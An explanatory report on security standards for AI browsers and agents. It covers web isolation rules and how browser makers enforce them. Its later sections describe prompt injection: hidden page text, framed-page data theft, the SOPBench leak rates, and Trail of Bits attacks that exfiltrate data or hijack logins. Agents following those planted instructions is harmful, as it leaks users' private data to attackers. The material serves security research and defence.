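# Security standards for AI browsers and agentic software: what exists, what is missing, and who would enforce them

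## What are AI browsers and agentic software, and what is a security standard?

An AI browser is a web browser in which an AI model can read pages and, in most products, click, type and navigate for the user. AI browsers are one kind of agentic software, which is any software in which an AI model takes actions for a person. Other kinds include coding agents and desktop assistants. A user can ask such a program to find a flight, fill in a school enrolment form or copy figures from invoices into an accounting system. The program then uses the websites the user would otherwise have visited, often signed in as the user.

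The security problem arises because the program reads text written by strangers while it has access to someone's email, shopping and bank accounts. Ordinary browsers keep a hostile page away from those accounts with rules such as the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one website reading another website's data. Those rules were not designed for an agent that moves between the sites itself. EU law regulates browsers with AI agents as browsers, but the August 2026 draft of the EU browser standard leaves them out.

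### User agents and their duties

Web engineers have an older and broader term, "user agent", for software that deals with websites on a person's behalf. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes many of the web's technical standards, and its Technical Architecture Group looks after the design of the web as a whole. On 22 October 2026 the group published *User Agents*, a Note edited by Yasskin and Capadisli (2026). *User Agents* applies the term to any software that deals with outside websites for its user, whether it only displays their content or also takes actions that the user has asked for or approved. Web browsers are the most common kind, but the term also covers search engines, voice assistants, and generative AI systems that summarise website content, help people navigate or carry out automated actions for them.

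Yasskin and Capadisli give every user agent three duties:

- **Protection.** Visiting a page should be safe. A page cannot install software or reach the computer's hardware just because someone opened it, and sites learn no more about the user than the user wants. Malicious code on one site must not reach the user's data on another.
- **Honesty.** The user agent explains what is happening in terms the user can follow. When it acts out of the user's sight, it shows which sources it relied on, what it did and what came of it.
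- **Loyalty.** The user's interests come before those of the company that makes the software, and before anyone else's. A maker may charge for its product, but it may not obstruct a user who wants to switch to another one.

The worked examples in the Note all come from conventional browsing: lock icons, tracking cookies, permission prompts, and copy protection for films. None deals with an AI agent that encounters a hostile instruction. Capadisli argues in W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026) that the duties follow from the relationship between software and user, not from how the software works, so new kinds of agent can meet them too. This settles who owes the duties, but developers still have to work out how an agent would carry them out.

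If a larger application clearly separates the part that browses outside content from the rest, the duties of a user agent apply only to the browsing part. That separation is hard to identify in an assistant that reads a page in one panel and reports on it in another. Both panels probably count as part of the user agent, since the editors include systems that summarise websites in the definition.

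### The products on sale in late 2026

For security, it matters most whether the model can act or only read, and whose logins it can use.

Some products only read web content. Google's Chrome browser has a side panel for the company's AI model, Gemini. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* lists uses such as summarizing long articles and giving help based on the user's open tabs. The panel also connects to the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive, so even a model that never clicks anything may have access to private data. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported in August that Google was opening the reading features to Android users across the United States while keeping the acting feature for paying subscribers.

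Auto browse, the Chrome feature that acts for the user, works in the browser the user is already signed in to. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user types a task, reviews a plan and presses a start button, and Gemini then works in its own tab. Gemini can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. It may hand control back to the user for steps such as finalising a payment or accepting terms of service, and Google aims to have it ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. Google calls the feature experimental and holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

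McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google had extended auto browse to that subscription in the United States and India. McNeal calls the tool cloud-based, but Google's instructions describe an agent in the user's local Chrome. The remote browser in those instructions is an alternative for Gemini Spark, another Google assistant.

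Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a whole browser of this kind, Comet. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that since September its agent has needed paid credits to control the browser. On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* on a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

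An extension can add similar abilities to another company's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces one for every paid plan of Claude, the company's AI model. The extension reads pages, follows links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. The user no longer has to approve each step, because a second model checks each planned action against the original request and blocks any that do not match. Because one company is responsible for the browser and another for the agent inside it, extensions complicate any rule addressed to "the browser maker".

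Other agents work in a browser on the vendor's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one for paying users that keeps running after they close their laptops. It starts with none of the user's cookies, tabs or saved passwords. When a site requires a login, the user types it into a form whose contents the model cannot see, and the session then stays open for later tasks until it expires. The agent therefore starts with no access to the user's accounts, but after a few months of use it may be logged in to many of them.

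Agents that run outside the browser can also control one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, connects to Chrome through the Claude extension and shares the browser's login state. Desktop assistants increasingly include their own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, from August 2026, says the built-in browser receives nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing sessions.

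OpenAI discontinued its AI browser, Atlas, on 9 August 2026, the date it had set in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. It moved Atlas's functions into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, is also no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which directs users to the cloud browser. A rule limited to products sold as browsers would have covered Atlas in July but might have missed the desktop app that took over its functions in August.

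### How much people use them

No one has a full count of AI agent traffic, and the available estimates differ widely. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) collects figures from vendors' own networks, with the caveat that each vendor sees a different part of web traffic and that Asia-Pacific is underrepresented. In 2026, for the first time, humans initiated less than half of the traffic on Cloudflare's network, which serves many websites. Most automated traffic does not come from AI agents, though. DataDome, a bot-detection firm, attributed 1.7% of requests on its network in June 2026 to AI of any kind, up 82% in a year. Ruishu, a Chinese security provider, put agent-driven traffic on its network at 8–12%.

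Cloudflare counted more than eighteen times as many daily requests from AI agents in September 2026 as a year earlier, though from a small base. Le Hegaret adds that a year earlier, people commonly expected agents to bypass browsers and call online services directly through programming interfaces. Agents still use websites because few services offer such an interface, and because a browser already handles logins, isolates sites from each other and lets a human step in.

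The best figures for individual products come from one firm, HUMAN Security, which sells controls on agent traffic. In August, according to its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), Comet produced 40.7% of the agent traffic the firm observed, the Claude extension 22%, ChatGPT Agent 19.8%, Codex 7.3%, and Atlas, in its last days, 4.1%. In June, Comet's share had been 47.6% and Atlas's 16.5%, so the shares change quickly. They also depend on which websites buy the firm's services.

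Most of this activity is research. In August, 80% of it went to product and search pages and 2.1% to checkout and payment, while work inside user accounts rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. An agent can encounter an attack on any page it reads, so the low payment figure does not by itself mean the risk is low.

### Prompt injection

Unlike ordinary browsers, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. Suppose someone asks an AI browser to summarise a pancake recipe. The page contains a line in white text on a white background, which the user doesn't see, asking AI assistants to finish with a fact about penguins. The summary lists the ingredients and then adds that emperor penguins breed during the Antarctic winter, which the user didn't ask about.

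This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry authority. The attack in the recipe page is ordinary text, so a filter that looks for malicious code won't detect it. Le Hegaret compares the danger to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone plants code in a web page and the victim's browser runs it. Ordinary text in a page, a document or another tool's output can be enough to attack an agent.

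The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft replies to emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other messages to an attacker. An agent in a signed-in browser could send those messages, while a side panel that can't send email could at worst write a misleading summary. Google and OpenAI warn users that their safeguards do not remove every risk.

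### Kinds of standard and kinds of proof

In computer security, the word "standard" covers documents with quite different purposes. A product can meet one kind of standard even if no standard of another kind exists for it yet.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | An existing example | What one for AI browsers might settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | How separately made programs work together | HTML, the language of web pages | How an agent identifies itself to a website |
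| Product requirements | Which properties a product must have | ETSI EN 303 645, for internet-connected consumer devices | Which actions need the user's confirmation |
| Test method | How to check for a property, and what counts as a pass | ETSI TS 103 701, the companion to EN 303 645 | Which attacks to try, and how many times |
| Management-system standard | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 27001, for information security | How a maker handles reports of new attacks |

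Password rules for household devices show how a standard, its tests and its enforcement relate. ETSI, a European standards body, requires in EN 303 645 that a device's password be unique to that device or chosen by its user. A companion document sets out how to test for this. Both documents are voluntary, but in April 2024 a British law came into force with much the same password rule, and a maker who sells non-compliant devices in the United Kingdom now risks a fine. Standards often gain force when a legislature adopts their content, or when a regulator or a large customer demands compliance.

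The W3C Note on user agents is at the weakest end of that range. W3C attaches a notice that neither it nor its members endorse Group Notes. The Note's editors, Yasskin and Capadisli, write that the duties are meant to take effect through the more detailed standards that browser makers implement, not to stand alone as requirements. They name regulators among their intended readers, so the vocabulary may be used more widely than the document's status suggests.

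Someone also has to check whether a requirement is met, a process called conformity assessment. In its least demanding form, the maker tests the product and declares that it complies. In an audit, an examiner compares an organisation's records, systems and working practices with set criteria and reports what falls short. An audit does not always lead to certification, in which an independent body states in writing that a product or an organisation's process meets a standard.

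Buyers easily misread what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers how a company manages information security, so a company can hold it while selling an agent that follows every hidden instruction it encounters. Vendors' tests of their own products, however careful, are not independent. Anthropic published figures on how often prompt injection succeeds against its Chrome extension. The attacks came from professional testers, but Anthropic ran the evaluation, chose the measure and decided when to retire an older test that its models had come to pass every time.

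## How are ordinary web browsers kept secure, and who enforces the rules?

No authority has to approve a web browser before people can download it. Browser security depends on technical rules that a few browser makers have agreed to build in, and on their power over the companies that vouch for websites' identities. Most of the rules deal with what happens when a person has a bank's website open in one tab and a page written by a stranger in another.

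### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser groups web content by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts match. The origin of https://bank.example/accounts is (https, bank.example, 443). The address gives no port, so the browser uses 443, the default for https. The path, /accounts, is not part of the origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) set out this definition for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols.

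Suppose a script on that accounts page tries to read data from four other addresses:

| Address | Scheme | Host name | Port | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| https://bank.example/statements | https | bank.example | 443 | Allowed |
| http://bank.example/accounts | http | bank.example | 80 | Blocked: scheme and port differ |
| https://login.bank.example/accounts | https | login.bank.example | 443 | Blocked: host name differs |
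| https://bank.example:8443/accounts | https | bank.example | 8443 | Blocked: port differs |

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the browser does this. When the browser loads a page, it labels the environment in which the page's scripts run with the page's origin. It also labels each piece of data with an origin. When a script requests data, the browser compares the two labels and refuses the request unless they match. Without this check, the stranger's page could use the login the browser already holds to quietly load and read the user's bank statement.

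Browsers treat http and https as separate origins because someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi can alter a page sent over unencrypted http. If the two counted as one origin, the altered page could read the encrypted one. Barth explains the use of the full host name with the example of a university whose students publish pages at example.edu while staff manage grades at grades.example.edu. The student pages should not have access to the grades. The student pages do share an origin with each other because only their paths differ, which Barth concedes is partly an accident of history.

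The policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page generally may not read information from another origin, but it may send requests there and display images or run scripts from there. Blocking all requests between origins would stop people from following links from one site to another. Because these requests are allowed, a hostile page can make the browser submit, for example, a transfer form to the bank, which may accept it because the user is logged in. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and banks have to defend against it themselves. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in one of the bank's own pages, so the script runs with the bank's origin and passes the policy's check.

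### Exceptions that a server can grant

A weather service may want scripts on any website to read its forecasts. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server allow this kind of sharing. According to MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, a guide for web developers, the browser adds the requesting page's origin to the request, and the server's reply lists an origin that may read the data, or an asterisk for any origin. If the page's origin doesn't match, the browser withholds the reply from the script.

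By then the request has already reached the server, which could be too late if the request deletes a file. So before sending a request that an ordinary web form could not have sent, the browser asks the server for permission in a message called a preflight. It sends requests that resemble form submissions without a preflight, because forms could always send them to any site and servers should therefore already have defences.

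The rules are stricter for logged-in data. By default, a script's request to another origin carries no cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. If the script asks to include them, the server's response must name the exact origin allowed, rather than use an asterisk to allow any origin, and must separately confirm that the server accepts logged-in requests. The site that holds the private data therefore decides which other sites may read it.

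### Limits on scripts, processes and devices

Content security policy gives a site some protection from cross-site scripting, which the same-origin policy can't stop. The site sends the browser a list of sources from which its pages may load scripts, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. A well-written policy also blocks scripts inserted directly into the page, so a malicious script posted in a comment under an article wouldn't run. But the site has to write the policy, and a loose one gives little protection.

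All these rules depend on the browser itself working properly. An attacker who finds a bug in the code that decodes images or runs scripts may be able to take over the part of the browser that handles web pages. Browser makers therefore run that part in a sandbox, a separate process that the operating system prevents from opening the user's files or starting other programs. The attacker then needs another bug to get out of the sandbox.

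Site isolation gives each site its own process, so an attacker who takes over one process should find only one site's data there. Google turned it on for most desktop Chrome users in 2018, a few months after researchers published Spectre, a processor flaw that let a script read memory it should not have been able to reach. A site is broader than an origin. The web.dev article *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that login.example.com and www.example.com belong to the same site if they use the same scheme, even if their ports differ. Two origins within one site may therefore share a process, with only the same-origin check between them.

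A web page can't use the camera, the microphone or the user's location until the user agrees to a permission prompt, and the browser records the answer for that origin. This stops pages from secretly spying on users, but it relies on people reading the prompt and understanding what they are agreeing to.

### Certificates and updates

An origin check does little to protect users if an impostor can answer in the real site's place, as an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi could do with a bank's site. To prevent this, a site that uses https presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. The browser accepts a certificate only if it can trace the signatures back to a root certificate on a list of trusted ones, known as a root store. Most authorities on the list can vouch for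 any website, so a single careless one puts everyone at risk, including people who only visit sites that got their certificates from other authorities.

Automatic updates fix flaws that other safeguards miss. Once a browser maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack people who haven't installed it. Installing updates without waiting for the user gives attackers less time to do this.

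### Who writes the rules, and who tests them

Several organisations share the work, and some important protections have no outside author at all.

| Protection | Who writes the rule | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy and CORS | IETF for the origin, WHATWG for most of the details | Web Platform Tests |
| Content security policy | W3C | Web Platform Tests |
| Sandboxing and site isolation | Each browser maker | Outside researchers look for ways around them |
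| Permission prompts | W3C for the functions behind them, each maker for the prompt itself | Web Platform Tests, in part |
| Certificates | IETF for the encryption protocol, the CA/Browser Forum for the authorities' conduct | Yearly audits and public logs of certificates |
| Automatic updates | Each browser maker | Comparison of release dates with known flaws |

WHATWG is a standards group steered by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It revises its standards continuously, and it took over some of W3C's subjects, including CORS. W3C (2013) put its own CORS specification to its members for final review that December, but WHATWG's *Fetch Standard* now defines the mechanism. Browsers had CORS well before either text was settled. Web Platform DX's *CORS* dates its arrival to June 2009 in Safari and Firefox and January 2010 in Chrome. Browser standards often record and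 tidy up what browser makers have already shipped, which helps explain why the makers follow them.

Web Platform Tests is a shared collection of small programs that check whether a browser behaves as the standards require. Mozilla keeps a copy with Firefox's source code, and Searchfox, a tool for browsing that code, lists separate CORS tests for redirects, for requests that include logins, and for preflights that return an error. When a preflight returns an error, the browser must not send the real request, and a test can check whether it did. Anyone can run the same test on every browser and compare the results.

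Passing the tests is voluntary, and no one certifies the browsers that pass. The original rule required browsers to refuse to follow a redirect after a preflight request. The current rule doesn't, but MDN notes that some browsers still refuse, so developers have to work around the difference.

### Root programmes

Enforcement is strongest for certificates. Certificate authorities and browser makers write the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing certificates, through the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum doesn't punish anyone who breaks them. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, notes that the companies whose software relies on certificates, above all the large browser makers, decide when to stop trusting an issuer. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, through which they set conditions for including authorities in their root stores and remove those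 that break them.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate issuers to follow the Baseline Requirements, from which no single organisation, including Google, can grant an exemption. From March 2027, Google will also require issuers to offer automated renewal for every type of certificate that Chrome trusts, and from September 2027 it will let each issuer keep only two root certificates in Chrome's root store. Google has considerable discretion over which issuers to include, because the policy requires each issuer's inclusion to bring Chrome's users more value than risk.

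Google can also change the rules for everyone at short notice. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys of a common type called ECDSA P-256. Websites that depend on such a key have just over three months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. The announcement formally applies only to Chrome, but few websites can do without its users.

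### The case of Entrust

Entrust, an American security company, sold certificates to large organisations for many years. The Baseline Requirements require an issuer to revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. In 2020 Entrust issued certificates with a weaker signature method than Mozilla's policy required, and at first decided to let them expire instead of revoking them. After criticism, it promised to revoke certificates on time, encourage customers to automate renewals, and follow rule changes more closely.

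Much the same thing happened four years later, in the spring of 2024. Entrust misread the rules for a type of certificate that includes verified company details, kept issuing faulty certificates after it knew of the problem, and was slow to revoke them. Mozilla (2024) judged the original mistakes relatively minor and objected mainly to how Entrust had handled them. It asked Entrust to submit a detailed report with measurable commitments by 7 June.

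Entrust delivered the report on the last day, and members of Mozilla's public mailing list criticized it. One compared the new commitments with those from 2020 and found several nearly identical. Another complained that Entrust had been charging customers extra for the automation it had promised to encourage. One participant argued that the market, not Mozilla, should punish Entrust for its prices, and another doubted that Entrust's shareholders would agree that its first duty was to web users rather than its customers.

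Google acted first, announcing on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates by default. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises. Google later set the cut-off at the end of 11 November, to coincide with the release of Chrome 131. Older certificates would work until they expired, but Chrome users visiting a site with a newer one would see a full-page warning. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it.

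Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones it had already broken. Apple also acted, covering certificates for email and timestamps as well as websites.

Entrust tried to stay in the business by checking applicants' details while another authority, SSL.com, issued the certificates. But on 29 January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust (2025) reported the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. Sectigo (2025) reported that more than half a million certificates had moved to its system by 25 September.

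The cut-off dates were a mild form of the sanction. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* explains that such a date is meant to phase out an issuer that has fallen short of the standard but poses no immediate danger. It offers little protection from a dishonest issuer, who could backdate certificates. Chrome made backdating harder by relying on the timestamps in public certificate logs. SSLMate would have preferred to limit the certificates' expiry dates rather than their issue dates. Companies could also choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own machines, and the sanction didn't affect Chrome on iPhones, because Apple doesn't let Google use its own certificate checks there.

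### When the danger is immediate

Browser makers moved much faster in October 2026 against eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (Google, 2026) reports that a researcher alerted Google on Saturday 17 October to eight certificates with guessable private keys. Anyone who worked out a key could impersonate any website. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) explains that such a key is normally a number of 77 or 78 digits, but all eight keys were below 256 and one was 4.

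Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours, Apple on Monday, and Microsoft on Tuesday. Chrome users didn't have to restart their browsers, because Google can send out a list of blocked keys separately from the browser. eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the website certificate business. Its shares had fallen 40% in the two days after the disclosure, although website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Its chairman also blamed compliance costs and competitors that give certificates away.

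Leaving did not end the matter. The Chrome Root Program found eMudhra's answers about its handling of keys unconvincing and, in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), set a cut-off of 16 November for certificates from eMudhra's one remaining root. eMudhra had to show that the problem went no further, and a regulator bound by ordinary rules of evidence might have found it hard to act on that basis.

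### Government and industry benchmarks

Official requirements for browsers exist too, but they mostly bind organisations that buy or manage browsers, and have little hold over the makers.

The US National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the National Security Agency, published a protection profile for web browsers in 2014. A protection profile is a list of security requirements that a laboratory can evaluate a product against. In 2015, NIAP reissued the browser requirements as an addition to its profile for application software. They include requirements on the same-origin policy, sandboxing and cookie handling. NIAP's evaluations matter to agencies that buy products for US national security systems, but a browser maker that sells only to the public can ignore them. The 2015 text is about a decade older than the AI browsers now on sale and doesn't cover agents.

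Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a minimum browser standard that binds the federal administration. In 2019 it tested four browsers against a draft of a new version, and only Firefox met every requirement. Chrome failed requirements such as a master password for stored logins and an option to turn off usage data collection. The results gave federal officials a reason to prefer Firefox, but the standard did not bind anyone else, and most other people kept using Chrome. That version also predates AI browsers.

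The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes benchmarks for configuring individual browsers. They are voluntary unless a contract or an employer's policy requires them. CIS revises them as browsers gain new settings, so they can keep up with products better than a government profile can. But the benchmarks can only recommend that administrators turn off or restrict an AI agent, not require its maker to build one that resists attack.

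ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026) would make many of the protections described above part of a standard tied to EU product law.

### Why this works, and whom it leaves out

The system is manageable because few companies are involved. Nearly every browser uses an engine, the software that interprets web pages, made by Google, Apple or Mozilla. Microsoft's Edge and many smaller browsers use Google's. A rule that all three companies adopt therefore reaches almost everyone on the web. But this arrangement also concentrates power, as Google's three-month deadline for P-256 keys illustrates.

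The rules also help because they rely on yes-or-no tests, such as whether two origins match or whether a certificate was revoked within five days. Entrust could dispute whether its lapses mattered but could hardly deny them. Much of the evidence was public, so outsiders with no official role could check the company's promises against its record. When a browser maker decides to act, updates put the decision into effect for users within days, or within hours in the eMudhra case. An issuer that loses the browsers' trust can no longer sell usable certificates to public websites, so the threat of losing that trust is more serious than many fines.

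It is less clear how well the system would deal with a browser maker that behaved like Entrust. Browser makers themselves run the root programmes that discipline certificate authorities. If a maker ignores a W3C standard, websites may break in its browser, researchers may publish the flaws they find, and some users may leave. These pressures have pushed browsers towards better security over the years. But no body in this system can withdraw a browser from use, including an AI browser whose maker builds in weak protections for its agent.

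## Which browser protections fail when software acts for the user?

The protections most at risk are the ones that keep websites separate. An ordinary browser blocks a script on one site from reading data on another, such as a bank's. An agent reads both pages on its user's behalf and can type what it read on one into the other. The browser still blocks such scripts, but the agent's actions don't trigger that check.

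### How an agent carries data between sites

Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can carry private information from one origin to another. A user asks the agent to do something on a page that holds private information, such as checking a recent order. Whatever the agent reads goes into its interaction history, a running record of instructions, pages and replies that the model uses at every later step. The agent then opens a page from another origin. Scripts on this second page still can't fetch anything from the first, but the order details are already in the history. If the model types them into a comment box, the browser treats this much like typing by the user.

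The same-origin policy has never stopped users from moving data between sites themselves. When someone copies an account number from one tab and pastes it into another, that person has decided to move it. An agent can move data the same way, but it may be following instructions that a stranger wrote.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker's page displays a bank's page in an embedded frame, a part of one web page that shows content from another site. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's scripts from reading the frame's contents. The user then asks the browser's agent to summarise the page. Text on the attacker's page instructs the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and to enter the summary in a form that submits itself to the attacker. The bank details pass from one origin to another without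 any script reading them.

This version works only if the bank lets other sites display its page in a frame and the browser sends the user's cookies there. Many sites with sensitive data don't allow framing. The reverse arrangement is more worrying. A hostile advertisement in a frame on a webmail page could contain instructions for the agent to copy out the surrounding emails, and the webmail site can't prevent this by refusing to be framed.

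### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built small test websites, gave each agent questions and requests, and recorded what it could read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that let it act on pages.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads passwords shown as dots |
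|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

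The researchers made the data theft work on Atlas in Agent Mode, where the outer page could steal data from the frame and the frame could steal data from the outer page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the attack, since their agents could read the frame and fill in a form. The researchers found no prompt injection that worked on these three, though they didn't try to write a sophisticated one. In one simple test, they told each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while the other three refused to follow instructions from web content.

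The study shows that those three products rely mainly on the model's ability to recognise hostile text to prevent a theft, although it doesn't demonstrate a theft in any of them. This protection is less predictable than the same-origin policy, which always produces the same result for the same two addresses, because a model that refuses a crude instruction may follow a better-written one.

The safer products were mostly the ones that could do less. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, with no indication that the page contained a frame, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot couldn't read frames or type into pages, but it was the only agent that read tabs from other sites without first prompting the user. Only Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts inside any page or frame, so an attacker who gained control of it could do far more than fill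 in a form.

Some agents also mixed up information from different sites in their memory of past chats. The test pages described the tastes of a fictional Alice, and near the end of the experiments Comet could list seven animals she had liked on various pages. This suggests that an attack could work without a hidden instruction. For example, a phishing page gives a false telephone number for the user's bank, and the agent stores it. When the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may no longer connect the stored number with the phishing page, even if it recognised the page as a fake at the time.

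According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the reports. OpenAI declined its report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the paper describes its Atlas test as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla had not replied when the paper appeared. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page lists Firefox both among those that declined and among those that never answered. The first mention was probably meant to be Perplexity, because the University of Washington later announced that Perplexity and OpenAI had declined and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer products, but the paper discloses the funding and anyone can rerun the tests with the published pages.

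OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, the only product on which an attack was demonstrated, but the desktop app and cloud browser that replaced it may also be vulnerable. In the other three products, users want the browser to read frames and fill in forms, so vendors can't simply remove those features. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in the paper that people avoid AI browsers for now, but on their project page they advise only caution.

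### How often data leaks in tests

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry private data across origins. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has 50 pairs of pages, made by combining ten kinds of private page, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, with five kinds of page where a leak would do harm (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). In each run, the agent first completes an ordinary task on the private page. It then gets another on the second page, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write down the private data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

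The researchers tested five browsers with six models between them. They ran each of the three open-source browsers 100 times for every pair of private page and attack site. BrowserOS, the most modern of the three, was tested with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks. Its violation rate was lowest, at 3%, when the data came from a personnel portal and the attack was on Reddit. When the attack was on Google Forms, the rate was 100% for nine of the ten kinds of private page. An attacker can own the whole page on Google Forms but controls only a post or a comment on Reddit. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the attacks to improve them, BrowserOS's lowest rate rose to 31%.

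Comet and Atlas needed manual testing, so each pair got only three runs, too few to say much about any single pair. Across all pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so changing the model made little difference. These runs used only the hand-written attacks, which had generally worked less well on the open-source browsers.

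Most of the pages were imitations generated by GPT-5.4, which protected real users, but real sites might behave differently. A smaller test of BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages gave rates between 40% and 100%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the imitations.

The benchmark also covers leaks with no attacker. In one test, BrowserOS opened a page that displayed a private page from another site in a frame. The user asked it to summarise the page and write the summary in a text box there. It copied private data into the box in every run, with all three models tested, though the request practically asks for this result. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained a hostile instruction, it leaked nothing. The leaks in these tests happened when someone told the agent to leak data, or when two sites shared a page and the user's request didn't distinguish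 between them.

The researchers' own defence, SOPGuard, reduced the rate on BrowserOS to zero, but it is a research prototype, not an update to the products on sale.

### Old attacks return in a new form

The security firm Trail of Bits reached similar conclusions by breaking into products it doesn't name. Its January 2026 *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an AI browser's environment into four trust zones. The first is the agent's chat, including its history and working state. The second is the outside servers that run the model. The third is the websites the user visits, each of which should stay separate from the others. The fourth is the wider internet, including anything an attacker controls.

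Every tool the agent has can move data between these zones, and the firm describes four kinds of movement that can go wrong:

- Untrusted text enters the chat, which is how a prompt injection arrives.
- Private data from a website enters the chat.
- The agent uses something from the chat to change the user's state on a website, for instance by logging in.
- Data leaves the chat for the outside network.

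Untrusted text alone may do limited harm. In one test, it made an agent announce that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. When an agent could also read private data and send it out, the same weakness allowed theft. Researchers got an agent to open a site where the user was logged in, read the user's name and send it out in a web address. In another test, a hidden instruction made the agent follow a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. Anything the user then typed, believing the account was their own, would have gone to the attacker.

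Like Le Hegaret, the researchers compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting. They compare the theft from a logged-in site to cross-site request forgery, because the agent's requests carry the user's cookies. But the old defences against these attacks don't carry over to agents. A bank usually guards against forged requests by checking that a form came from its own page. An agent that opens the bank's site and fills in the real form passes that check. A content security policy doesn't stop an injected instruction either, because the instruction isn't a script.

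Being on a genuine, well-run site does not protect the user. Trail of Bits stole data from a test user's Instagram account by sending the user a direct message. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent read the hostile message and followed its instructions. Instagram's certificate was valid, and the attacker needed only the ability to send a message. The same risk applies to any site that shows one user's writing to another, which includes most large sites.

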